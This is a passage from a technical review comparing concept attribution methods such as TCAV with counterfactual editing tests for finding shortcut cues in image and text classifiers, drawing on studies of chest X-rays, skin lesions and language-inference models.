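| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT only |
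| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither model |

BERT had nine confirmed cues and RoBERTa had six. For the three cues confirmed only in BERT, RoBERTa's average change was below 3 points and the confidence interval included zero in all three training runs, yet RoBERTa had passed the check on misleading examples for all ten cues. A model can make the errors we would expect if it relied on a cue, even when there is no clear evidence that the cue causes them.

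The "neither model" result in the last row of the table is uncertain because only 27 distinct pairs were available for that cue. The average fall in BERT was larger than for two of the cues that the test confirmed, but with so few pairs, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall that large. Ravuru and Srivastava think the result is consistent with BERT not using the cue, but it is also consistent with BERT using it about as much as the other cues.

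The test confirmed no cues on two collections of film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" had average odds ratios of about 5, yet removing the cues changed the output by an average of 0.26 points on one collection and 0.67 on the other. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the model had not learned these words as shortcuts, since they express the sentiment it is supposed to detect. The design of the edits probably contributed to these small changes. A negative review had to remain negative after editing, so an editor who removed "terrible" had to leave or add other unfavourable wording. The result shows that the model did not depend on those particular words, but it could still depend on words of that kind.

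Confirmed cues can guide repairs, because the same rules divide the training data into groups with and without each cue. On HANS, a test built to expose reliance on shared words, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed within 1.2 points of its original level. On the task of classifying online comments as toxic or not, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Repairing the film-review model for cues that the test had not confirmed barely changed its accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

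### Edits that change more than the cue

An image generator learns the correlations in its training images and can reproduce them when it edits. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found that an editor guided only by a written prompt could also remove the chest drain when told to remove a collapsed lung. The two usually appear together in the training images. An editor told to remove the drain might likewise erase signs of the collapsed lung. That would change the correct answer, and the test would exaggerate the model's reliance on the drain.

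RadEdit reduces this problem with two masks. At each step of the redrawing, it applies the prompt only inside an "edit" mask and restores the original content inside a "keep" mask. The rest of the film can adjust slightly, which prevents visible seams. Somebody has to supply these masks, and another method that generates its own often included the drain in the area it marked as collapsed lung.

Pérez-García and colleagues reversed the test by using RadEdit to remove the collapsed lung from films while keeping the drain. The correct answer changes from positive to negative, so a model that detects the disease should change its output, while a model that detects drains would not. The real test set had only 16 films with a drain and no collapsed lung, but editing produced 628. A classifier that was 93.3% accurate on ordinary test films got only 17.9% of the edited ones right.

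Flawed edits could also have caused those errors. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore tested a second classifier, which had learned from other data to outline collapsed lungs and drains as well as to detect the disease. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the ordinary films and 81.7% on the edited ones, so flawed edits are unlikely to explain most of the first model's drop in accuracy. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the second model's 12-point drop to mild reliance on drains, but imperfect edits could also have contributed. A similar comparison with COVID-19 films gave a clearer result. After editing removed the signs of disease, a model that had learned to tell two hospitals apart fell from 99.1% to 5.5%, while a sounder model went from 74.4% to 76.0%.

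Newer editors still have this problem. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can satisfy the instruction and still alter another finding or move a medical device. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adds that a generated image may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier's, and that the two can be hard to separate.

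Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use several checks that a tester could adopt. An instruction to change nothing should return the same X-ray, and reversing an edit should restore the original. Separate classifiers should find that the target attribute changed and the others did not. When their editor changed the apparent direction from which the X-ray was taken, the classifiers detected the new direction in 99.6% of images. However, the classifiers' reading of whether there was fluid around the lungs matched the original status in only 72.6%, and none of the three rival editors exceeded 76.2%. Some of the mismatches must be classifier errors, so the figures overstate the unintended changes by an unknown amount.

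### Fills that act as new cues

Masking doesn't require a generator, but a black rectangle is itself a conspicuous feature. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of photographs and tested them on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. The predictions often changed even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, most of the new predictions had little to do with its contents.

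Masking irrelevant parts of a medical image can also change a model's answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a model correctly labelled "tumor". With irrelevant areas masked, the model answered "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A tester who covered a hospital tag on that scan and saw the answer change might wrongly conclude that the model relied on the tag.

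With a vision transformer, the tester can leave out pieces of a picture instead of painting over them, because this type of network divides a picture into pieces and can process an incomplete set. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoided the bias. Retraining a model on masked pictures also helps, but the tester then examines a different model from the one people will use. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and fit a simple linear correction to its outputs, so that answers on masked inputs agree better with answers on whole ones. This correction might also hide part of a real effect, because removing evidence ought to change some answers.

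Testers can add a control by masking an irrelevant area of the same size. If covering the tag lowers the output by 0.20 and covering an empty corner lowers it by 0.15, the tag itself may account for only about 0.05. More natural fills reduce the black-rectangle problem, but Sridhar and colleagues note that they can introduce other artefacts.

### Cues that nobody can edit alone

A patient's age or sex shows in many parts of a chest film, whereas a tag sits in one place. Xing and colleagues point out that a mask cannot capture such widespread changes, so the editor has to redraw the whole film. The tester also has to decide what should stay the same. Hearts and bones change with age, and if the edited film shows an older heart, the test measures the heart's effect together with that of every other change.

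Goyal and colleagues' definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing any others. This may be impossible if two concepts exclude each other. Even testing how a doctor's sex affects a model that recognises doctors is hard, because the replacement doctor would need the same clothes and pose. In text, UNMASK cannot test topic or style because nobody can write either as a simple rule.

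### Cues that back each other up

A flawless edit can still give a misleading result if the model needs only one of several cues. Suppose a model's output is 4 × max(tag, lesion), where each signal is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

| Film | Output without the tag | Output with the tag | Effect of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a lesion | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Without a lesion | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the tag from a film with a lesion changes nothing, because the lesion alone is enough to produce the full output. Adding the tag to a film without a lesion raises the output by 4. If 90% of tagged films show a lesion, removing all the tags lowers the average output by only 0.4. If 10% of untagged films show one, adding tags raises the average by 3.6. Both results are correct for the same model, but a tester who only removes cues from typical positive cases could miss the shortcut almost entirely.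 Testing both directions and reporting films with and without other evidence separately is safer.

Removing several cues together is another way to expose backups. UNMASK does this when a text contains more than one of its cues, but the test then measures the effect of the whole edit, and each cue's own contribution may be smaller. On the online comments, all ten cues passed the joint test in BERT, but interjections did not pass when the system removed only one cue at a time (p = 0.068).

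Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, measure such overlaps for models that read an image and a text together. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, uses generators to propose edits to both inputs and keeps edits that change the model's answer. It needs only the model's scores. It then runs all four combinations of original and edited inputs. If $v$ is the log-odds of the original answer, with the original inputs listed in brackets and any others edited, the contributions of the image, the text and their interaction are

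$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing)$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the tag and the lesion, the same formulas give contributions of 4 each and an interaction of 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. The negative interaction means that each cue can replace the other.

Hasić and colleagues look for shortcuts by comparing an input's three contributions with those of other inputs and flagging unusual combinations. They then edit the image or text to find which part changed the answer. To test this method, they planted a small corner marker in 2% of a set of digit pictures, a misleading "Site:" line in 2% of the accompanying texts, and a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest films with reports. They evaluated only cases in which the model demonstrably followed the planted cue against other evidence.

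The method located the image cues accurately. The overlap between the edited area and the planted cue, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the corner marker and 0.84 for the hospital marker, compared with 0.56 and 0.15 for the best competing methods. For the text cue, the method and one competitor both scored 1.00. At a strict threshold, the method flagged every case with a planted image cue and 73.8% of those with a text cue, with no false alarms. A looser threshold raised the figure for text to 81.0% but also produced false alarms on 4.4% of clean digit inputs and 6.7% of clean chest films.

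These tests were small, with at most 15 inputs per group of digits and 10 per group of chest films. InterSHAP, an older method that generates no counterfactual edits, separated shortcut cases from clean ones about equally well, so the edits' main advantage was locating the cue. Hasić and colleagues also warn that a common shortcut may not look unusual. If a model used the drain on most of its positive films, that reliance would be part of its normal pattern.

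Like concept attribution, a counterfactual test cannot show that a model is wrong to use a cue, even when the effect is precise and confirmed. In Ravuru and Srivastava's test on online comments, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 66.8 points, and removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered it by 52.1. The insults had the larger effect, but they are also much better evidence that a comment is toxic.

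## The two approaches compared on planted shortcuts

Concept attribution and counterfactual tests can disagree about the same model, and for an ordinary model there is usually no independent record of what it uses. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "attractive". For a model that predicts the "attractive" label, TCAV ranked arched eyebrows as the most helpful attribute for both men and women, followed by the absence of bushy eyebrows. Attributions based on intervening on the attributes gave different results. The paper describes this difference as expected, because TCAV finds its directions without considering cause and effect. The disagreement alone cannot show how much the model depends on eyebrows.

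Researchers have better information about a shortcut when they plant it themselves. They add a cue to the training pictures of one class, train a model, and then insert the same cue into new pictures to see whether the model's answer changes. This last step is needed because a model trained on a planted cue may still ignore it. The result is a trustworthy measure of reliance because inserting a cue they designed is close to a perfect edit.

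That last step is also a counterfactual test. Researchers who use it as the reference have already assumed that counterfactual tests beat concept attribution, so their experiment can't show it. They can still find out how well concept attribution predicts the measured effect, and how much a tester loses by using rougher edits. A few experiments avoid the problem by using a different reference, such as what the researchers trained the model to detect.

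In an early comparison of this kind, concept attribution scores followed the same pattern as measured accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each network. They measured accuracy on pictures without captions, which stays high only if the network uses the object itself. They also fitted one CAV to the objects and another to the captions, with the remaining pixels shuffled. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high for every network, and so was the TCAV score for the object. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This visual match between curves for two classes shows that TCAV can track reliance on a prominent cue, but it gives no error rate.

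### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger test in 2022, with three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming the breed of a dog. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on those of children who had not reached puberty.

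To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they calculated a spurious score. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for a picture without the cue, $x^{+}$ is the same picture with the cue added, and $j$ is the class in which they planted it, the score is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 untagged films as something other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 72 of those 80 answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 72/80, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score exceeded 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Models in between belonged to neither group, so the experiment compares near-total reliance on a cue with almost none. A model that relies moderately on a cue, as many deployed models probably do, would be harder to diagnose.

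They then used three measures to judge each explanation method:

- The known-cue measure checks whether explanations of a spurious model point to the cue when the auditor tests for it.
- The unknown-cue measure checks whether a spurious model's explanations differ from a normal model's when the auditor sees only pictures without the cue.
- The false-alarm measure checks whether a normal model's explanations resemble a spurious model's when the pictures do contain the cue.

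The concepts tested with TCAV on the hand X-rays were the planted cues and six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues trained each concept's classifier 100 times and compared the resulting scores using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

When used to test for the planted cue, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur. Every blur model had a spurious score above 0.85, so TCAV missed a large effect. A blur alters the whole background, so a single direction in the activations may describe it poorly, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

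TCAV did not reveal the planted cue when it was not among the concepts tested. The scores for the wrist, the finger joints and the other clinical concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. This does not prove that the scores were identical, but an auditor would have had no reason for suspicion. ACE, which finds its own concepts by cutting pictures into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

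TCAV did better on false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that its scores did not falsely indicate reliance in the normal models, although they gave no false-alarm rate. Heat maps of important pixels did worse. On hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that used the tag, and still 0.46 to 0.61 for models that ignored it.

### Whether people rejected the faulty model

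Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, or with none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

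| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed TCAV users rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2, compared with 4 from informed people who saw no explanation. Uninformed TCAV users rated it 3, which was significantly lower than the 4 from people without explanations but not a rejection.

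The median ratings support TCAV less than that result suggests. TCAV users rated the spurious model one point below the normal one with or without the warning. The warning also lowered their rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, so general suspicion may explain part of the spurious model's low rating. The study also had no group that saw the same dog with and without the cue. Informed participants with access to the model could have made that comparison themselves, which for a tag takes little more than pasting one into the image.

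A later study suggests that people may overlook a problem even when a concept-based explanation shows it. Participants in *When more precision is worse* (2026) did not seem to care whether such an explanation showed that the model had used the scene's background in its decision. But the volunteers who pruned Yuksekgonul and colleagues' bottleneck models did remove misleading concepts, and accuracy rose. These volunteers were explicitly asked to delete whatever made no sense, which may explain the difference.

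### The reply that explanations contain hidden information

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that Adebayo and colleagues' measures use different units for different kinds of explanation, so their values are not comparable, and that the measures lack a clear zero point. In a toy example with a striped cue, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure and a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965. This makes the heat-map figures above hard to interpret. It matters less for the TCAV results, which came from a different statistic.

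Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human observer with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models, using new pictures.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 means the explanations contain no information the classifier could use, and the scale is the same for every kind of explanation. Cardozo and colleagues tested the score on two sets of computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted cue.

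| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Every score was above 0.5, including for pictures without the cue. Some heat maps of three-dimensional shapes identified the spurious models perfectly, even though a person would see nothing unusual in the maps. Concepts were the least informative overall and helped mainly when the picture contained the cue. Without the cue, accuracy on pictures of the affected class was between 0.53 and 0.65.

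This is good evidence against the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown cue, but it does little to solve the practical problem. Each classifier learned from 140 labelled models and then judged others with the same kind of cue, so the cue was unknown only in a limited sense. An auditor normally has one model and no labelled collection of similar ones, and anyone who could build that collection would already know what to look for. The figures also provide little evidence about TCAV, because Cardozo and colleagues tested concept model extraction, a different method that reads concepts from a model's activations. They agree with Adebayo and colleagues that people often cannot see the traces of a cue in an explanation.

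### Hide and Seek

Tokas and colleagues present Hide and Seek (October 2026) as a form of concept attribution, but it is also an automated counterfactual test. To find out whether a model uses smiles to recognise men, for example, it proceeds as follows:

1. SigLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a common space, converts the phrase "a photo of a person smiling" into a vector. The method subtracts the average vector for text, since text and pictures occupy different regions of the space, and then adjusts the vectors of all the concepts so that they no longer overlap.
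2. It selects the 50 pictures from a large pool that best match the vector.
3. It divides each picture into patches and marks those whose similarity to "smiling" is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. These make up about 7% of the patches.
4. It hides the marked patches in seven ways, including black, white, noise, a blur and a reversal of the colours. It keeps the version that, according to SigLIP, removes the most "smiling" and the least of anything else.
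5. It runs the model on the original and the masked picture and subtracts the two probabilities for "male".
6. It averages the differences, leaving out failed masks, and divides the average by the standard deviation of the differences.

Choosing among seven fills should make it less of a problem that a black patch can act as a new cue. Hide and Seek needs neither labelled examples of the concept nor access to the model's internals, so it works on systems that TCAV cannot examine. In tests on ten image-captioning models, including GPT-4o, hiding a necktie made captions less male-centred in nine. Hide and Seek was also faster than TCAV, taking 238 seconds for the CelebA experiments on one graphics processor, compared with 350. Examining a second model would take it about six more seconds, while TCAV would have to be run again from the start.

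Dividing by the standard deviation in step 6 can hide a shortcut, though. Suppose hiding glasses lowers the output by 0.10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and hiding a hat lowers it by 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Glasses then score 2 and the hat scores 1, although the hat has three times the average effect. A cue that matters only when the other evidence is weak would have this kind of uneven effect.

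To compare the methods, Tokas and colleagues trained three image networks on CelebA and on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. They measured reference effects by blacking out each concept in 100 pictures, using human-drawn outlines for CelebA and automatically generated ones for COCO-Stuff. This gave 52 class-concept pairs for CelebA and 2,060 for COCO-Stuff. They calculated the rank correlation between the reference effects and each method's scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

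In a second experiment, Tokas and colleagues planted a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, in a fixed position on the training pictures. They varied the share of pictures with a block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and trained a model at each rate. As the blocks became more common, the models came to depend on them and lost accuracy on clean pictures. The scores for real concepts should therefore shrink, so the researchers averaged the size of those scores and correlated the average with the drop in accuracy.

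The paper is inconsistent about how it measured the decline. The text refers to accuracy on clean pictures at four rates, while the caption of the results table refers to the difference in accuracy between clean and marked pictures at eleven rates. A positive correlation is the right result under either measure, and the p-values for TCAV are consistent with a sample of eleven models.

| Method | Agreement with masking, CelebA | Agreement with masking, COCO-Stuff | Planted cue, CelebA | Planted cue, COCO-Stuff |
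|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.19–0.32 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Post-hoc bottlenecks, three versions | 0.14–0.29 | 0.02–0.21 | −0.84 to 0.71 | −0.63 to −0.28 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.42–0.62 | 0.26–0.34 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Hide and Seek did best in every column. TCAV's two correlations in the planted-cue experiment had opposite signs, and neither was significant (p = 0.42 and 0.20).

### How much the numbers prove

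The reference favours Hide and Seek because both rely on masking. If covering part of a face disturbs a network regardless of what the mask hides, the disturbance affects both the reference and Hide and Seek's scores, but not TCAV's. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this concern. The reference and Hide and Seek differ in how they locate the concept and fill the masked area. Hide and Seek also kept its lead on CelebA when it drew its pictures from other face collections (0.57 and 0.46, against 0.32 for TCAV), but changing the pictures does not remove the shared reliance on masks.

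TCAV had another disadvantage on COCO-Stuff, where it learned its concepts from a separate collection of labelled pictures. Tokas and colleagues found so many wrong labels in this collection that they discarded 27 of its 170 concepts. Any remaining errors would have affected TCAV but not Hide and Seek, which doesn't use those labels.

Hide and Seek's COCO-Stuff figures are low for a method that measures nearly the same thing as the reference. Many of the 2,060 pairs probably join a class to a concept that has almost no effect on it, and the ranking of such small effects is mostly noise. But the figures also show that two reasonable ways of masking the same concept can give quite different rankings, so a single masking test is weak evidence about a small effect.

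The planted-cue experiment is less circular because it uses accuracy as the reference, but it never scores the block. An auditor who suspected the block would fit a CAV to it, and Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that TCAV would then detect it. The experiment instead tests whether scores for hair, glasses and other real concepts shrink as the model stops using them. TCAV is badly suited to this test because its score does not depend on the sizes of the sensitivities. The score therefore need not fall as they shrink, and for a concept that no longer matters it would tend towards 0.5 rather than 0.

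Eleven models are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. TCAV's correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.75, so TCAV may track the change moderately well or not at all. Hide and Seek's 0.85 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.5 to 0.96, which is still a clear success.

Each method also has blind spots that the numbers don't reflect. Hide and Seek cannot test properties that have no location in the image, such as lighting. It would also have difficulty with the background blur that TCAV missed, because masking the blurred area would hide the background too.

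### Classifiers trained to detect a known concept

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained control classifiers to each detect one feature of a skin lesion, such as its pigmentation. They used that feature as the reference and checked whether an audit could recover it. These are real clinical features, not artificial marks, so they overlap and vary as natural cues do.

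Their counterfactual audit used an image generator with seven settings, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use. The researchers moved one setting from 0 to 1, kept the others and the generator's random starting noise fixed, and recorded the change in the classifier's output. They did this from four starting points. They decided before the audit that a control would pass if its own feature had the largest positive effect, and that effect was significant, from at least three of the four starting points.

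The audit failed this rule. A control classifier that was supposed to detect blue-whitish veil responded much more to two other features, from all four starting points. The control caused the failure because only 41 of the 33,126 images had a clear veil. Its two groups of training images therefore differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. The classifier had evidently learned the accompanying features, and the audit reported them. TCAV passed the same control, but only because its examples of "veil" came from the same labels and had the same accompanying features.

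Rahman and colleagues then built 16 controls for four features, pairing training images that differed in the target feature but were closely matched on the other six. They compared the audit with two versions of TCAV, their own and the one in the Captum software library. They also ran a regression that predicts a classifier's output from estimates of all seven features and the image's colour, without changing any image. The last column gives the rank correlation between results for classifiers that differed only in their random starting point.

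| Method | Controls recovered | Consistency after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, own version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
| Regression | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The same model labelled the images for these controls and the generator's training images, so a shared error could have helped the audit. With labels from a second model, the audit recovered all 12 controls for three features. The fourth feature had too few suitable images.

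TCAV recovered 11 of the 12 controls built on ResNet-50, a conventional image network, but none of the four built on a vision transformer. On ResNet-50, it was nearly as good as the audit. Captum was tested on three controls with default settings, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, as happens at layers close to the output. Rahman and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the versions and layers they tested.

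The regression's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the matching had largely removed the associations between features that make regression misleading. On real melanoma classifiers, where the features occur together, the regression ranked blood vessels highest, while the audit found larger effects for pigmentation. Further analysis suggested that the classifiers do respond to blood vessels, but that side effects of the generator's settings partly cancelled the response.

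Those side effects are the audit's main weakness. Raising the pigmentation setting increased measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations but measured veil by 7.2. The audit therefore shows a classifier's combined response to everything that changes with the setting, and attributing the effect to pigmentation alone takes more analysis.

Statistical significance was also a poor guide. Rahman and colleagues audited 18 classifiers they had trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses, and 13% of the individual tests gave a significant positive effect. Four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors. These models responded to the images without having learned anything about melanoma. A margin that accounts for each classifier's normal range of outputs separated nearly all the real controls from the shuffled ones for three of the four features. A tester who finds a small but significant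 effect of a chest drain could make the same comparison with models trained on shuffled labels.

### Improved concept directions

Most of these comparisons used CAVs fitted with an ordinary classifier, and better vectors might do better. In *Navigating Neural Space*, the researchers planted a cue that, like the blur, has no particular location, by brightening 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. The cue's true direction was again found from counterfactual pairs, in this case films with and without the brightening. Pattern-based CAVs were significantly closer to that direction than classifier-based ones in all 13 layers examined, even though the classifier-based ones separated the two groups of films better. An improved TCAV could therefore plausibly catch some of the cues that the standard version misses, but a more accurate direction doesn't by itself show that TCAV would detect the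 cue.

Attempts to repair models provide indirect evidence. If a CAV captures a cue accurately, suppressing the model's response along it should remove the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repair methods on small, deliberately biased image datasets. Two of the methods used CAVs, and a third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, added edited pictures to the training data. The explanation-based methods generally outperformed the others, and counterfactual distillation improved the models most consistently. Bender was also lead author on the paper that introduced counterfactual distillation. However, a method can repair a known shortcut well without being good at detecting one.

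### Planted cues and natural ones

Both approaches probably perform better on planted cues than on real ones such as chest drains. A planted tag has a fixed shape, appears in only one class and is unrelated to the bones in the film. A chest drain varies in shape and position, and is correlated with the disease, the patient's posture and other equipment. These correlations can mislead TCAV, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) also found for classifier-based CAVs. Counterfactual testing is also more difficult with a drain, which is harder to edit cleanly than a tag. The advantage that counterfactual tests have on planted cues may therefore shrink when the edits are poor.

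A fairer test of the two methods would vary how strongly the chest drain predicts a collapsed lung in the training X-rays, from not at all to almost perfectly, and train several models at each level. Researchers could measure the drain's influence on each model with TCAV and by editing X-rays, then compare both scores with the model's errors on real X-rays that show only the drain or only the collapsed lung. Such X-rays are scarce, so researchers would first need to collect many more.

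## Finding a cue that nobody has named

TCAV and counterfactual tests both need a candidate cue. When Adebayo and colleagues left the planted cue off their list of concepts, TCAV did not reveal it. Counterfactual tests have the same limit, because nobody can edit out a cue they have not thought of. UNMASK used a language model to propose candidates from the training text, but some of the patterns it listed were in the data and not used by the trained models.

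Concept methods could add most in discovering cues, because they can draw candidates from what the model computes. Those candidates usually have no names. Factorisation and sparse autoencoders return directions in the activations, and other methods return groups of pictures or image patches, so a person still has to identify each candidate.

### Grouping pictures by their explanations

A model that uses a shortcut may reach the same answer in different ways for different pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, look for this with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

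1. For every picture of a class, work backwards through the model and divide its output among the pixels. This gives a heat map whose values add up to the output.
2. Group similar heat maps by spectral clustering, which links each map to those it resembles and looks for sets with few links between them.
3. Look at examples from each group and decide what the model is using.

SpRAy found four strategies that a classifier of everyday photographs used to identify "horse". One used the horse and rider, and another used hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two used a source tag in the corner, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Counterfactual edits confirmed that the model relied on the tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" output, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

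The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heat maps, so a cue they found in a second model is better evidence that SpRAy can find an unknown cue. This model, a neural network, needed square pictures, so the software padded their borders. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Inspecting heat maps by hand for all 20 classes had not revealed this, but SpRAy split the aeroplane maps into distinct groups. The researchers then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

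SpRAy compares heat maps position by position, so it works best for a compact cue that stays in roughly the same place. People still have to judge the cues it finds, for example by deciding whether hurdles are acceptable evidence of a horse.

### From an odd group to a labelled cue

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) extend Reveal2Revise, a four-stage framework that reveals a cue, models it as a direction in the activations, revises the model, and evaluates it again. They tested it on skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They planted a cue in each dataset, and the image datasets also had real ones, such as rulers beside lesions and pacemakers on chest X-rays.

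To reveal cues, they grouped pictures by the relevance of the network's internal channels as well as by pixels. They also grouped the channels themselves, looking for unusual ones, and divided each class into its typical strategies. No single view was enough:

| Cue | View that exposed it | View that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler beside a skin lesion | Pictures grouped by internal channels | Pictures grouped by pixel heat maps |
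| Extra brightness on chest films | Pictures grouped by internal channels | Unusual channels |
| Noise in half of one diagnosis's ECGs | Unusual channels, typical strategies | Unusual recordings |

The ECG noise formed its own group but did not look unusual, because the model normally used it for that diagnosis. A search for outliers could miss a chest drain on 60% of positive films for the same reason. Brightness was hard to find because the example pictures for the relevant channels did not make it apparent.

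Pahde and colleagues detected every cue they considered with at least one view, but they knew which cues to expect. An auditor without that knowledge would have to examine every odd group, and some groups would reflect rare but valid medical reasoning. The study therefore shows that the evidence exists, but not how often an uninformed auditor would find it.

Once a person has recognised a cue in a few pictures, the second stage makes it easier to find the other pictures that contain it. The analyst fits a CAV to the first few pictures and ranks the whole dataset by how far each picture's activations extend along it. A person checks the highest-ranked pictures, corrects the labels and refits the CAV. For pacemakers, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.70 at an early layer of one network and 0.98 at a later layer. It also helped find pictures whose rulers or pacemakers were missing from the existing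 labels.

### Describing the cue in words

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, reduce the human part to reading a sentence. Their method is for vision transformers and works on the patches that these networks process:

1. Average each picture's patch activations in the last block and split the pictures into two clusters.
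2. Take the 20 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster, and find the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster.
3. Have one model caption these patches and a language model summarise the captions as a suspected shortcut.
4. Let a person choose the suspicious cluster, or choose it automatically. The automatic rule favours a cluster that comes mostly from one class, where the model is confidently right about that class and confidently wrong about the other.
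5. Remove similar patches from new pictures and retrain the last layer.

The researchers tested this on coloured plasters beside harmless skin lesions, letters on knee X-rays, and Chinese watermarks on pictures of cartons. The summaries were easy to understand. One described "blue and yellow circles on white backgrounds" in the skin pictures.

Fifty people read the summaries without seeing any pictures and identified the shortcut 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for guessing. But all the summaries came from the cluster that the automatic rule had chosen, and the researchers had checked that the right cue was among the options. Participants never had to decide whether a model had a shortcut. The result shows that people can recognise a good description, which is easier than auditing an unfamiliar model.

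The automatic rule also depends on the few pictures where the cue appears outside its usual class. The knee validation set had 200 pictures of arthritic knees, and 2.5% of them had the marker, so only about five pictures could show the model being confidently wrong because of it. If every picture with a cue came from the same class, no picture could show this error.

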